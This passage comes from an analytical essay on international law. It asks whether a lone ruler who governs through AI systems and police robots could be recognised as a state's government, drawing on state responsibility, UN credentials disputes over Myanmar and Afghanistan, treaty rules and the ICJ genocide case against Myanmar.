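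A ruler whose machines shot demonstrators would still be the state's government, though he would very probably put the state in breach of the strict human rights limits on killing in police work. Pavlopoulos finds no requirement that a government be willing to honour the state's international obligations. In a 2013 report excerpted by the ICRC, the UN investigator Christof Heyns warned that states could use lethal autonomous robots to suppress domestic enemies and terrorise the population. He thought such machines would struggle to meet the limits on killing in police work.

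### Does a government have to consist of people?

States are legal persons, so the law needs rules for whose conduct counts as a state's. The standard rules are in the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. International courts treat many of these articles as customary law, although they are not a treaty. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations.

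Article 4 attributes to the state the conduct of its organs, including any "person or entity" that has that status under the state's own law. Article 5 covers others whom the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a private company that runs a prison. Under Article 7, the state answers for such officials and bodies even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions, as long as they act in an official capacity. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

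Suppose a solo ruler's police robot kills a foreign visitor. If the ruler ordered the killing, his order is an act of the state. If the robot was following a general instruction to shoot anyone who crossed a line, the state is responsible because he deployed it with that instruction. Neither case requires a new theory, because a human decision connects the state to the killing.

The case is harder if the robot malfunctions and shoots someone its instructions protected. If a soldier did this on duty, Article 7 would apply. If the robot is merely equipment, it has no authority to exceed, and the visitor's government would have to point to something the ruler did or failed to do, such as deploying the robot without proper tests or failing to shut it down. The ruler could pass a law making the police system an organ of the state. Although the word "entity" in Article 4 might seem to cover such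 a system, an act of the state must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group, according to the Commission's commentary on Article 2.

Scholars generally start from the people who use an AI system. Bérénice Boutin, in *State Responsibility in Relation to Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), examines a state's responsibility both for using military AI and for failures in developing or buying it. Rebecca Crootof, in *War Torts* (2016), worries that an autonomous weapon could cause serious unlawful harm that no one intended, and proposes that states pay for it. Governments negotiating over autonomous weapons at the United Nations agreed in 2019 that humans cannot transfer accountability to machines. These positions all keep people or states responsible for what AI systems do, and none makes an AI system a government.

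Attribution is also separate from recognition, because it determines whether the state is responsible for an act, not who may act for it. The articles therefore cannot prove that a government must consist of people, but they show how deeply lawyers have built that assumption into the law. Pavlopoulos makes the same assumption when he writes of persons claiming to govern, though he was not considering machines.

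The assumption should do the ruler little harm while he is alive, because he is a person, claims to be the government, and can issue orders in his own name. Merely approving whatever an AI system proposed would probably not weaken his position. The rule against puppet governments concerns subordination to a foreign entity, and it seems not to cover a man who depends on his own software. Other governments would struggle to find out how much of the thinking was his, and they seldom try with presidents who rely on human advisers.

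### When the ruler dies

If the ruler dies and the machines keep enforcing his standing orders, the country has lost the only person who clearly met that requirement, even though the machines still collect taxes, keep the border closed, and police the streets with robots that arrest people for insulting him.

The state would almost certainly survive its ruler. Rebels drove President Siad Barre out of Mogadishu in January 1991. Somalia had no functioning central government for most of the following decade, and then had weak transitional ones until 2012. Other governments continued to treat Somalia as a state, and it kept its United Nations membership and remained a party to its treaties.

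Somalia had no one with a clear right to act for it. In 1992, the English High Court considered who governed the country in a dispute over the proceeds from a cargo of rice that a ship had been unable to deliver to Mogadishu because of the fighting. Lawyers for an interim government claimed the money on Somalia's behalf. The judge refused to release it to them, although Somalia still existed and could still own money.

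People can sometimes fill such a gap for a while. In January 1992 a diplomat at Somalia's UN mission asked the Security Council to take up the crisis, and the Council treated this as a request from Somalia, though the government that had run the mission was gone. By December the Council had authorised an American-led force to enter the country without the consent of any Somali government. In 1945 four foreign powers declared that they had assumed supreme authority in Germany, including all the powers of its government, and other states accepted them as Germany's government. Both countries remained states, and others could identify the human beings who acted for them.

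After the ruler's death, the authority to speak for the state would depend first on whether its constitution named a successor. If Pavlopoulos is right that a constitutional claim can outweigh control, the ruler's daughter, living abroad, might become the state's lawful head even if she did not control its machines. No case has tested his theory on facts like these.

If the ruler left no successor, the state would probably have no government, even if the streets were orderly and the machines kept publishing decrees. Pavlopoulos counts issuing a legal instrument as one way of claiming to be the government, but on his account a person or group has to make the claim. The obvious candidate would be whoever learned to command the machines. That person would have effective control within days and, if no constitutional rival appeared, a respectable case for being the government under the traditional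 test.

The machines' conduct after the ruler's death would raise a similar problem. Article 9 attributes to a state the conduct of people who exercise governmental authority because the official authorities are absent, such as a committee that keeps a town running after its officials have fled. But the article refers to a "person or group of persons", which may not cover machines. A foreign government whose citizen the machines had imprisoned would have a stronger argument if it relied on the ruler's earlier decision to deploy them. The state would still be responsible for that decision, though there might be nobody left in its government to receive the complaint.

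Outsiders might not find out that the ruler had died. The Taliban's founder, Mullah Omar, died in 2013, and his colleagues concealed his death for two years while continuing to issue statements in his name. AI systems that could imitate a ruler's voice and appearance might hide a death for longer. Foreign governments would then be dealing with a government that had no living ruler, and once they found out, they would have to decide which of its commitments to accept.

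In the recognised one-man states, other people take over when the ruler dies. When Pope Francis died in April 2025, the cardinals handled the Holy See's routine business until they elected Leo XIV the following month. In Swaziland, two queens served in turn as regent between Sobhuza's death in 1982 and Mswati's coronation in 1986. A solo ruler could copy these arrangements by naming an heir, but the heir would then have a reason to want him gone.

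### Rhodesia and a minority of one

The objection from self-determination has a strong precedent. On 11 November 1965 the government of Southern Rhodesia, a British colony, declared independence. It represented the white minority, about one in twenty of the population. The next day the UN Security Council called on all states not to recognise this "illegal racist minority régime". On 20 November the Council's *Resolution 217 (1965)* declared that the declaration of independence had no legal validity and called on states to have no diplomatic relations with the regime. It also called on Britain to end the rebellion and let the people of the territory determine their own future.

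The Council adopted both resolutions by ten votes to none, with France abstaining. No state ever formally recognised Rhodesia, even though Ian Smith's government had an army, a working administration and, on the declaratory view, a serious claim to have founded a state. Most lawyers now explain the refusal by saying that a state cannot be created by denying a people's right to self-determination. This is an important exception to the rule that meeting the factual tests for statehood is enough.

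Non-recognition did not bring the Rhodesian regime down quickly. *Resolution 217* was largely an appeal to states to do their utmost to break off economic relations and to stop supplying oil. The Security Council imposed mandatory sanctions on selected goods in December 1966 and extended them to most trade in 1968. South Africa and Portugal, which then ruled neighbouring Mozambique, kept trading with Rhodesia without recognising it. British warships patrolled off the port of Beira for nearly ten years while oil reached Rhodesia by other routes. Traders disguised the origin of Rhodesian exports, and from 1971 American law allowed imports of Rhodesian chrome for several years.

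Rhodesia's economy grew strongly until the mid-1970s. The country's position worsened when Portuguese rule in Mozambique collapsed and the new government there closed the border in 1976. South Africa pressed Smith to settle, and a guerrilla war forced the regime to call up more and more of a small white population. Elections in 1979 brought in a black prime minister under a constitution that protected white power, but other states still refused to recognize the country. In December 1979 the territory returned to British authority, and it became independent as Zimbabwe the following April.

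Rhodesia lasted fourteen years without recognition, but with neighbours willing to trade. Isolation added to its costs, though the war and the loss of a friendly border probably did more to end it. A solo ruler would need trading partners as much as Smith did, but he would not face the same shortage of soldiers, so the pressure that finally brought Rhodesia down might be weaker against him.

The Security Council objected to Rhodesia's government partly because a small minority ruled everyone else without their consent. It seems worse for a solo ruler, one person in ten million, to do this than for one person in twenty. But the Council was also dealing with a colony in which settlers had excluded the majority on grounds of race, against the wishes of the colonial power that still had legal responsibility for the territory. A ruler who excludes everyone equally is more like an absolute monarch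 than like Ian Smith, and states recognise absolute monarchs.

The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations between states supports this narrower reading. Its provisions on self-determination refer to a government that represents the whole people "without distinction as to race, creed or colour". A solo ruler could say that he makes no such distinction, and his critics could answer that he still does not represent the whole people. The critics seem to have the better reading, but states have not treated the wording as a general ban on autocracy. A ruler whose machines enforced racial exclusion would be much closer to the Rhodesian precedent.

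An incumbent is therefore unlikely to lose recognition on the Rhodesian reasoning. That reasoning is not much stronger against someone who seizes power, because a seizure creates no new state. Under Article 41 of the responsibility articles, states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by a serious breach of a peremptory norm, which is a rule from which no state may depart. The International Law Commission lists self-determination among those norms. But Pavlopoulos concludes that an authority can apparently be a state's government even if its rise breached such a norm.

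The case of a new state is different, because Rhodesia was one. A founder might take territory by force and declare independence over the objections of the people living there. Most such territories would not be colonies, and the founder might not rule by race, so the Rhodesian precedent would not automatically bind anyone. But the state he was leaving, and any government that wanted to refuse him recognition, could still make the legal argument that those people had not chosen the new state, and even complete control of the territory would not answer it.

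## Who decides who speaks for a state at the United Nations?

Foreign ministries can avoid announcing which governments they recognise, but the United Nations General Assembly has a seat for each of its 193 member states and must either let someone occupy it or leave it empty. In most years it approves nearly all the delegations together, without a vote. When two authorities claim the same seat, it has often postponed the decision and let the existing envoy stay. Myanmar's military rulers and the Taliban have both been waiting for their countries' seats since 2021.

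### From a signature to a seat

A delegate to the Assembly needs credentials signed by the head of state, the head of government or the foreign minister. These are supposed to reach the Secretary-General at least a week before the session opens in September. The Assembly then appoints nine member states to its Credentials Committee, which examines the documents and reports back. China, Russia and the United States normally have places, and the other six change from year to year. The committee usually meets in November or December, so delegates speak and vote for two or three months before anyone formally approves their credentials.

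The UN Credentials Committee examines credentials only lightly when nobody disputes a seat. According to its *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2021), 86 states had sent formal credentials by the time the committee met. Another 105 had sent only a copy, or a letter or note from their mission in New York. The committee accepted all 191 on the understanding that the missing originals would follow. It accepted the envoy of Nicolás Maduro's government in Venezuela even though the United States dissociated itself from that decision.

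The committee had rival letters for each of the other two member states, Myanmar and Afghanistan, and deferred both decisions. Under the Assembly's rules, a delegate whose admission another member has challenged sits provisionally, with the same rights as other delegates, until the committee reports and the Assembly decides. A deferral therefore usually keeps the sitting envoy in place without any government having to vote for him.

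That result is usual but not guaranteed. In 1997, after fighting between Cambodia's two prime ministers, the Assembly deferred its decision and left the country's seat empty. Nichols reported for Reuters that in 2021 the committee's chair, Sweden's ambassador, declined to tell reporters whether the sitting envoys would still represent Afghanistan and Myanmar.

The committee only makes a recommendation, which the Assembly can change or reject. Each Assembly member has one vote and none has a veto, so the great powers have less formal control there than in the Security Council. But the Assembly seldom reconsiders what the committee has agreed, and all three great powers are usually among the committee's nine members.

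### Why UN officials say this is not recognition

The rules for rival claims date from the dispute over China. In 1949 the Communists won the civil war on the mainland, and the Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan but kept China's seat. In March 1950 Secretary-General Trygve Lie circulated a legal memorandum arguing that members were confusing recognition with representation. Each state makes its own political decision about whether to recognise a government, but the members decide together who represents a state at the United Nations. To settle representation, the memorandum suggested asking whether the new government had effective authority and whether most of the population habitually obeyed it.

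Members could not agree on a test. Britain proposed one close to Lie's, and Cuba wanted to add the general consent of the population and respect for human rights, but the Assembly adopted neither. Resolution 396(V), passed in December 1950, recommends that members judge each dispute on its own facts and by the aims and principles of the UN Charter. It also recommends that other UN bodies take the Assembly's attitude into account, but provides that this attitude does not by itself affect any member's relations with the state concerned.

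In 1970 the UN's Legal Counsel went further, describing the examination of credentials as a procedural matter that did not involve recognition at all. Governments often have to sit in the same hall as delegates of governments they do not recognise, and they could hardly do so if approving a delegation's credentials counted as recognition by every member. A state can also recognise a government that does not hold its country's UN seat. Russia recognised the Taliban in July 2025, and more than a year later an envoy of the fallen republic still held Afghanistan's seat.

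Roth thinks the disclaimers change little. He argues that when two authorities claim one seat, the credentials process necessarily works as collective legal recognition. He seems right about the effect, even if not about the legal form. States have no other procedure for deciding together who governs a country, so a UN agency that receives letters from two rival authorities, or an English judge weighing a marginal case, is likely to look at what the Assembly did.

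Because Resolution 396(V) is vaguely worded, a solo ruler could not claim a right to the seat by proving that his machines controlled the country, as he might have under the British proposal. But the resolution also does not disqualify a government for having no human followers.

### China, South Africa and the first Taliban government

The government in Beijing controlled nearly all of China, but that was not enough by itself to win the country's seat at the United Nations, and it waited 22 years. Through the 1950s the General Assembly voted each year not to consider the matter, and from 1961 it required a two-thirds majority for any change. In October 1971 members rejected the two-thirds requirement, then voted 76 to 35, with 17 abstentions, to seat the People's Republic and expel the Nationalists. They did this through Resolution 2758, not through the Credentials Committee, and no single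 opponent could block the change once a majority wanted it.

China was already a member state, and the vote only changed who represented it. The founder of a new state would have to apply for membership, which requires a Security Council recommendation that any of the five permanent members can veto.

South Africa's government lost its place in the General Assembly in 1974, although no rival was claiming it. The Assembly had rejected the delegation's credentials since 1970 in protest at apartheid, but still let it take part. In October 1974 Britain, France and the United States vetoed a Security Council proposal to expel the country. The next month the Assembly's president, Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, ruled that a delegation with rejected credentials could not participate, and members upheld his ruling by 91 votes to 22. South Africa remained a member of the United Nations, but its delegates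 did not return to the Assembly until 1994.

The Legal Counsel had warned in 1970 that if no rival government claimed the seat and the credentials were in order, rejecting them to keep a member out would amount to suspending it, which the Charter allows only on the Security Council's recommendation. The Assembly rejected the credentials anyway. A large enough majority can therefore exclude a government simply because it objects to how that government rules, although the legal basis is weak.

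The Taliban first took Kabul in September 1996 and came to hold most of Afghanistan. Each year the General Assembly deferred its decision on who should represent the country, and the envoy of the government the Taliban had driven out kept the seat. The Assembly still had not decided when American and Afghan forces overthrew the Taliban in late 2001.

### Two sets of envoys for Myanmar

Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021. On 26 February the country's ambassador in New York, Kyaw Moe Tun, asked the General Assembly for the "strongest possible action" against the coup. The new rulers dismissed him the following day. Aung San Suu Kyi's elected government had appointed him, and he refused to leave his post. The deputy whom the army named to replace him resigned.

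For several months in the first half of 2021, Kyaw Moe Tun spoke for Myanmar in the General Assembly while the army's envoys represented it at the Human Rights Council in Geneva and at the UN's economic commission for Asia and the Pacific. UN bodies mostly decide for themselves whom to admit to their meetings, and the Assembly had not yet made a decision on Myanmar's representation that they could follow.

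Neither the World Health Assembly in May nor the International Labour Conference in June seated a delegation from Myanmar. At least some of these bodies said they were waiting for guidance from the General Assembly, but in December it deferred its decision, which gave them little guidance. A year later Myanmar's place at the Human Rights Council was empty too, according to TRT World's *UN again blocks Myanmar military from taking UN seat*, although Kyaw Moe Tun still sat in the General Assembly. The International Court of Justice, by contrast, allowed the army's representatives to appear for Myanmar in 2022.

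A ruler loses less if his country's seat in a UN body is empty than if his opponent holds it. He has no vote there in either case, but an opponent in the seat can also denounce him in the country's name.

### The deferrals from 2021 to 2025

By September 2021 the Taliban had taken Afghanistan, and the Assembly had to settle who represented both Afghanistan and Myanmar. Myanmar's army-controlled foreign ministry had written on 18 August, and Kyaw Moe Tun sent his own letter three days later. Afghanistan's ambassador, Ghulam Isaczai, wrote on 14 September, and the Taliban's foreign ministry wrote six days after him. According to TRT World's *Afghanistan, Myanmar won't be let into UN for now*, Myanmar's army put forward Aung Thurein, a military veteran, and the Taliban put forward Suhail Shaheen, a spokesman based in Doha.

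The committee deferred both decisions on 1 December, and the Assembly approved its report the following Monday. UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats* reported that the current ambassadors would stay for the time being. Isaczai gave up his post later that month, and Nasir Ahmad Faiq, a colleague from the same mission, took over. The deferral therefore protected the former government's mission even after its ambassador had left.

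In December 2022 the Assembly again put off deciding who would represent Afghanistan and Myanmar, along with a new dispute over Libya. Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022) noted that the committee could still return to the question before the session ended in September 2023. The committee did not change the envoys, and another deferral followed in 2023.

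By 2024 the exchange of letters had become routine. Myanmar's foreign ministry wrote on 13 August and Kyaw Moe Tun on 16 August. Faiq wrote on 3 September and the Taliban a week later. The UN Credentials Committee's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024) records that the committee postponed both cases without a vote on 20 November. The Assembly approved the report on 6 December, also without a vote. On 12 December 2025 the Assembly approved another deferral on Myanmar by consensus, according to a statement by the opposition National Unity Government carried in BNI's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative*.

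The committee does not give reasons for its deferrals, but the most likely one is that its members disagree and can all accept a deferral. China and Russia support Myanmar's rulers, while the United States has imposed sanctions on dozens of them. The amount of territory a government controls does not explain the deferrals well, since the Taliban hold nearly all of Afghanistan and Myanmar's army has been fighting for large parts of its country, yet the committee deferred its decision on both. A ruler who seized power with an automated army might control his country at least as completely as the Taliban do and still have to wait.

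### The contest of 2026

Min Aung Hlaing, who led the 2021 coup, retired as head of the armed forces and became civilian president in April 2026, and has been seeking recognition abroad since then. In September, Arab News reported, his foreign ministry publicly said that Kyaw Moe Tun had been out of the civil service since February 2021 and accused him of treason and of misusing state money and the mission's premises. It also called his place at the United Nations "merely a temporary arrangement" because the committee deferred its decision every year, which is a fair description of the procedure.

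The committee's nine members for 2026 were the Bahamas, Belgium, Benin, China, Jamaica, Russia, Uganda, the United States and Vanuatu. Kyaw Moe Tun kept the seat, but news accounts differ on how. Radio Free Asia (2026) reported on 2 December that the choice between the two sides had been postponed to the next year, which left him in place. The Burmese broadcaster DVB (2026) reported a day later that the committee had confirmed him without a vote, in a text dated 18 November.

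If the committee accepted his credentials, it ended five years of deferrals and chose a side. If it deferred, the army's government can try again in 2027 from the same position. Radio Free Asia's account of a deferral seems more likely, because it matches earlier years and because China and Russia would probably have asked for a vote on an outright acceptance. The committee also adopts its deferrals without a vote, so a reporter could easily have mistaken agreement to leave him in place for agreement to approve him. Only the wording of the committee's 2026 report can settle which of the two happened.

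In *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026), which Burma Campaign UK published on 3 December, 191 civil society organisations welcomed a decision to "retain the credentials" of the ambassador and called it a public rejection of Min Aung Hlaing. The groups had campaigned for this result, and they overstated it if the committee only deferred its decision.

The committee's 2026 decision on Afghanistan is less clear, because neither broadcaster reported it. A reasonable guess is that it deferred the decision again, as it has dealt with the two countries together since 2021. Faiq still held the seat in September. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* reports that he missed his turn to speak that month because he was at another event.

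By then, Myanmar's rulers had tried the route from coup leader to civilian president that worked for General Oligui Nguema in Gabon. It did not win them Myanmar's UN seat, at least in the first year. One difference from Gabon is that Kyaw Moe Tun already held the seat.

### What the seat gives and what it withholds

Whoever holds a country's seat casts its vote. In March 2022 Kyaw Moe Tun voted for the resolution condemning Russia's invasion of Ukraine, although Myanmar's ruling generals had publicly defended the invasion. A ruler who doesn't control the seat can therefore see his country vote against his closest ally.

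The seat also makes a country eligible for posts in the Assembly. Afghanistan was elected a vice-president of the coming session, and in June 2026 diplomats of the fallen Afghan republic, which had governed nothing for almost five years, issued a statement on the election (Embassy of Afghanistan in Ottawa, *Statement of the Coordination Council of the Diplomatic and Consular Missions*, 2026). The envoy also has diplomatic status, and Kyaw Moe Tun has the use of a building that the government at home claims as its own.

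Speaking for a state at the United Nations does not give an envoy power at home. Kyaw Moe Tun can speak about air strikes in the Assembly but cannot stop them, as the organisations that welcomed his success pointed out in the same statement. Faiq likewise cannot open a girls' school in Kabul.

Both regimes wanted the seat partly because they hoped recognition would bring relief from sanctions and access to money abroad, The New Arab reported in 2021. The seat may help with these but doesn't guarantee them. Maduro's envoys sat in the Assembly for years while the United States kept sanctions on his government. Some foreign relations are also possible without the seat. The Taliban run embassies, and Myanmar's generals have found partners abroad.

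In the seizure case, much would depend on the old government's ambassador in New York. The ruler's police robots could not reach him there, although they could reach his family at home. Myanmar's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun, has stayed for more than five years despite a plot in 2021 to kill or injure him. Another ambassador might resign or change sides, which would make the new ruler's claim much stronger, but the ruler might still not get the seat at once. In 2009, after coups in Guinea and Madagascar, only the new rulers submitted credentials, but the Assembly deferred its decision and let the previous representatives take part provisionally.

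### Should the Assembly say openly who governs?

The international lawyer Rebecca Barber argues that the credentials process is a poor way to settle disputes over who represents a state. UN officials insist that it only checks paperwork, while others read it as a judgment on who governs. She proposes that in contested cases the General Assembly should pass a separate resolution stating which authority it regards as the legitimate government, and recommend that states and international bodies take that view into account.

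The Assembly has taken a position on which government is lawful before. In 1948 it declared that a lawful government existed in Korea, and it openly sided with the ousted presidents of Haiti in 1991 and Honduras in 2009. After the Honduran resolution, the UN's legal office advised the Secretariat to admit only representatives authorised by the ousted government. The health and labour bodies lacked guidance of this sort in 2021.

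Such a resolution would not bind states, and Barber accepts that governments and courts could still reach their own conclusions. But it could carry legal weight as evidence of what most states thought. She cites the International Court of Justice's opinion on Namibia, where the judges accepted that an Assembly resolution can sometimes determine a legal situation as well as recommend action. A declaration against a solo ruler could, for example, make other governments more hesitant to treat his consent to foreign troops as valid.

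She thinks the Assembly could call Myanmar's military regime illegitimate and name the National Unity Government as the people's representative. She considers a resolution rejecting the Taliban less feasible because no other government is available to replace them. The Assembly could instead set out what it expects of the Taliban before anyone confers legitimacy on them.

Her proposal would give clearer answers, but only if a majority were willing to give them. In June 2021 the Assembly voted 119 to 1, with 36 abstentions, to call on Myanmar's army to respect the previous November's election. The resolution did not say who the government was, and it would probably have lost some votes if it had. An open debate is also risky for the ousted side, because it could end in a weak majority or a defeat. A deferral lets its envoy stay on without having to win a vote. If a solo ruler's weapons frightened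 his neighbours, his opponents might prefer not to raise the question.

Barber also sees a trend toward democratic legitimacy in the record since the 1990s. She finds that in this period the Assembly never accepted the envoy of a regime that had forcibly overthrown an elected government when the ousted government had put forward its own. But this finding rests on a small number of disputes, and it covers only cases in which the Assembly had rival envoys to choose between.

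### When no rival claims the seat

The General Assembly usually accepts even a coup government's delegation if no rival delegation claims the seat. In 2024 the committee accepted the delegations of Burkina Faso, Gabon, Guinea, Mali and Niger, all countries where soldiers had taken power since 2020. Dozens of states recognised Guaidó instead of Maduro, but nobody submitted credentials for a rival delegation in 2019, 2020 or 2021, and the Assembly accepted Maduro's each time.

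An incumbent solo ruler would be in an even stronger position. His ambassador is already in New York, and he or his foreign minister can sign next year's letter as they signed the last one. The committee checks who signed the letter, so whether the state's police are human is irrelevant to that check. Governments that objected could try to reject his delegation as they rejected South Africa's, but they would need a majority in the Assembly and would have to set aside the Legal Counsel's advice. In 1974, most member states agreed in opposing apartheid. A ruler who oppressed all his subjects equally might not unite so many governments against him, and several would have reason to worry about the precedent.

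A solo ruler's own diplomats could cause him more trouble. In February 2011 Libya's mission in New York turned against Muammar Gaddafi, who was still the country's recognised leader. He tried to replace it with a former foreign minister, who could not get an American visa, and then turned to a Nicaraguan. That September, after the rebels had taken Tripoli, the General Assembly voted by 114 to 17 to seat the rebel council's delegation. A solo ruler who still held his capital could dismiss a disloyal ambassador and sign the credentials of a new one, but the new ambassador would have to get into the United States.

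## What can only a recognised government do in treaties, courts and war?

States are the parties to treaties and international lawsuits, but they can act only through people who represent their governments. If other states refuse to accept a ruler as the government, he has trouble making new commitments for his country, though its old ones still bind it. He may also lose his personal immunity from arrest, and a rival may gain the power to invite in a foreign army. These last two risks are the most serious for a solo ruler because he is the whole of his government.

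### Signing for a state

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can commit the state to a treaty by virtue of their office. Anyone else normally needs *full powers*, a document in which the state's competent authority names someone to negotiate or sign a treaty, or to express the state's consent to it. If a person signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. The convention defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons", so a solo ruler could probably not give them to an AI system, though he would hardly need to, since a head of state can sign for himself.

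But the convention does not specify who the head of state is when two people claim the office. For a treaty between two countries, the other country decides which claimant to accept. Hasar (2025), in *Recognition of Governments and the Prohibition of Intervention*, notes that some governments have concluded bilateral agreements with the Taliban while explicitly refusing to recognise them. He also classes treaty-making as an optional relation that a state may lawfully withhold, so a ruler has no legal complaint if other states refuse to sign.

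A treaty with many parties usually has a depositary, which keeps the original text, receives signatures and ratifications, and notifies the other parties. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for more than 500 treaties. A depositary checks that documents are in proper form and must act impartially. If a state disputes how the depositary has done this, Article 77 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires the depositary to refer the question to the other parties or to the competent body of the organisation concerned. A depositary is not supposed to choose between governments, and where two authorities claim to represent the same state, the Secretary-General has generally followed the General Assembly.

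Vietnam's army drove the Khmer Rouge government out of Cambodia's capital in 1979, but that government kept the country's UN seat. In October 1980 its envoy signed the two main human rights covenants for the state, then called Democratic Kampuchea. Mongolia, East Germany and several of their allies protested that only the government in Phnom Penh could take on obligations for the country. The Secretary-General circulated the protests, and the signatures stayed on the record. An ousted government that keeps its UN seat may therefore be able to sign treaties for a country that a solo ruler controls.

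The founder of a new state would find it harder to join treaties. In 1989 the Palestine Liberation Organization wrote to Switzerland, the depositary of the Geneva Conventions, to join them in the name of the State of Palestine. The Swiss government replied that it could not decide whether the letter counted as an accession, because states disagreed about whether a State of Palestine existed. Switzerland accepted a Palestinian accession in 2014, after the UN General Assembly had voted to treat Palestine as a non-member observer state.

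### Why old treaties outlast the government that signed them

A new government inherits its predecessor's treaties because the party to a treaty is the state. *Who is a legitimate government in exile?* (Talmon, 1999) gives the usual account, that a government is only the state's "representative organ". A change of government therefore leaves the state's obligations in place.

In February 2025 the Taliban declared that the earlier Afghan government's 2003 accession to the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, had no legal validity. But a state can leave the treaty only by giving written notice to the UN Secretary-General and waiting a year. The notice, like a signature, must come from someone entitled to act for the state. An unrecognised ruler may therefore be unable to leave treaties he dislikes, while a recognised incumbent could withdraw from many of them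 by letter.

Inherited treaties can also help him. Agreements on borders and rivers continue to bind the neighbours, whatever they think of him.

The ruler's own treaties would be less secure. After the People's Republic took China's UN seat in 1971, it told the Secretary-General that everything the Nationalists had signed in China's name since 1 October 1949 was void, on the grounds that they had stopped being the government that day. Taft's award in the Tinoco case supports the opposite result for a ruler who really governed, so a successor who tried to void a solo ruler's treaties might well lose. But a foreign government considering a thirty-year agreement with him would have to take the risk into account, and would probably want its benefits early.

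### Who appeared for Myanmar at The Hague

In November 2019 The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice for genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Both countries had joined the Genocide Convention, which lets one party take another to the Court. Aung San Suu Kyi went to The Hague that December to defend Myanmar. In January 2021, shortly before the coup, her government filed objections to the case.

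Ko Ko Hlaing, the junta's minister for international cooperation, represented Myanmar when the Court heard those objections in February 2022. Fortify Rights' *World Court rejects military junta's objections, genocide case to proceed* recounts that civil society groups, including Fortify Rights, had warned the Court that it risked legitimising the junta. The opposition National Unity Government also claimed to speak for Myanmar and had announced that it was withdrawing the objections. If the Court had accepted that announcement, the case could have gone straight to the question of genocide. The judges instead heard the junta's lawyers argue the objections, and rejected all of them that July. The headnote of the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022) lists four objections, the first being that The Gambia was not the "real applicant".

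In 2022 the Court heard the junta, while the General Assembly kept the elected government's ambassador, Kyaw Moe Tun. Joan Donoghue, the Court's president, opened the hearing by observing that the parties to a case are states, not particular governments. This is correct, but it does not explain the difference, since the Assembly's members are states too. A better explanation may be that each body kept using the channel it already had. For the Assembly, that was the ambassador. At the Court, a state acts through an agent, whom its foreign ministry would normally appoint, and the army had taken over the foreign ministry. This explanation is an inference, because the Court did not explain its choice at any length.

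The International Court of Justice's merits judgment in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*, dated 19 November 2026, again names Ko Ko Hlaing as Myanmar's agent, now as a minister in the president's office. His counsel included Talmon, the scholar of governments in exile. In the same month Kyaw Moe Tun kept Myanmar's seat in the General Assembly, so two authorities hostile to each other were acting for one state in two principal organs of the United Nations.

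The judges held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide during its military's "clearance operations" in northern Rakhine State. Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the Court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the acts as killings, serious bodily or mental harm, and measures to prevent births, committed with intent to destroy a substantial part of the Rohingya. The judges also found that Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide by civilians who joined the attacks, punish those responsible, pass the laws the convention requires, or preserve evidence as the Court had ordered in 2020. They voted fourteen to one to reject one claim, that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private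 persons to commit genocide, according to the unofficial guide *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*.

The six dissenters accepted that the army had committed serious abuses, but thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain its conduct. The majority found genocidal intent to be the only reasonable inference.

Myanmar has to let displaced Rohingya return safely, compensate them where restitution is not enough, and report to the International Court of Justice within two years. According to Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026), the judgment binds the state but does not decide whether any commander is guilty. If the National Unity Government took power next year, it would inherit these duties from the army that had overthrown it.

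In a statement published by Burma Campaign UK, campaign groups also concluded that the military has no legitimacy to represent Myanmar at the United Nations. That is a reasonable political argument, but the Court did not rule on it. The Court had let the military's ministers represent the state for nearly five years.

Enforcement of ICJ orders is weak. Outlook India's *Myanmar Calls ICJ Genocide Ruling 'Unfair'* notes that if Myanmar does not comply, The Gambia's remedy is to go to the Security Council, where China, one of Myanmar's few lasting partners, has a veto. A solo ruler with a similar patron could probably ignore such an order for years. But if his country had accepted the Court's jurisdiction before he took power, he could not prevent other states from suing it, and the Court's Statute lets the judges decide a case even if one side stays away.

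### Bringing a case

Defending a case is easier for a disputed government than starting one. In October 2009 the authorities who had taken over in Honduras that June sued Brazil at the International Court of Justice because the ousted president, Manuel Zelaya, was sheltering in the Brazilian embassy. Zelaya's foreign minister told the Court that the ambassador who had filed the case did not represent Honduras. The Court took no further steps, and in May 2010 it removed the case from its list at the request of a newly elected government. The General Assembly had openly sided with Zelaya but has not done so with either government in Myanmar, which may partly explain the difference. Even so, a solo ruler who had seized power could have to defend lawsuits at the Court while being unable to bring any.

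Hasar counts the right to sue in national courts as a privilege that a state may deny to a government it does not recognise. American judges have long refused to hear claims from governments that Washington does not recognise, and a claim can expire before recognition comes. In 1938 the US Supreme Court considered a claim to money that the Russian government had deposited with a New York bank in 1916. The United States had not recognised the Soviet government until 1933, and by then the time limit for suing had passed. The Court held that the limit had kept running despite non-recognition, because the representative of the fallen Provisional Government could have sued in Russia's name throughout.

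### Immunity from arrest abroad

A serving head of state is immune from arrest and trial by other states. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister is also immune, even when accused of war crimes. After leaving office, a leader keeps immunity only for official acts.

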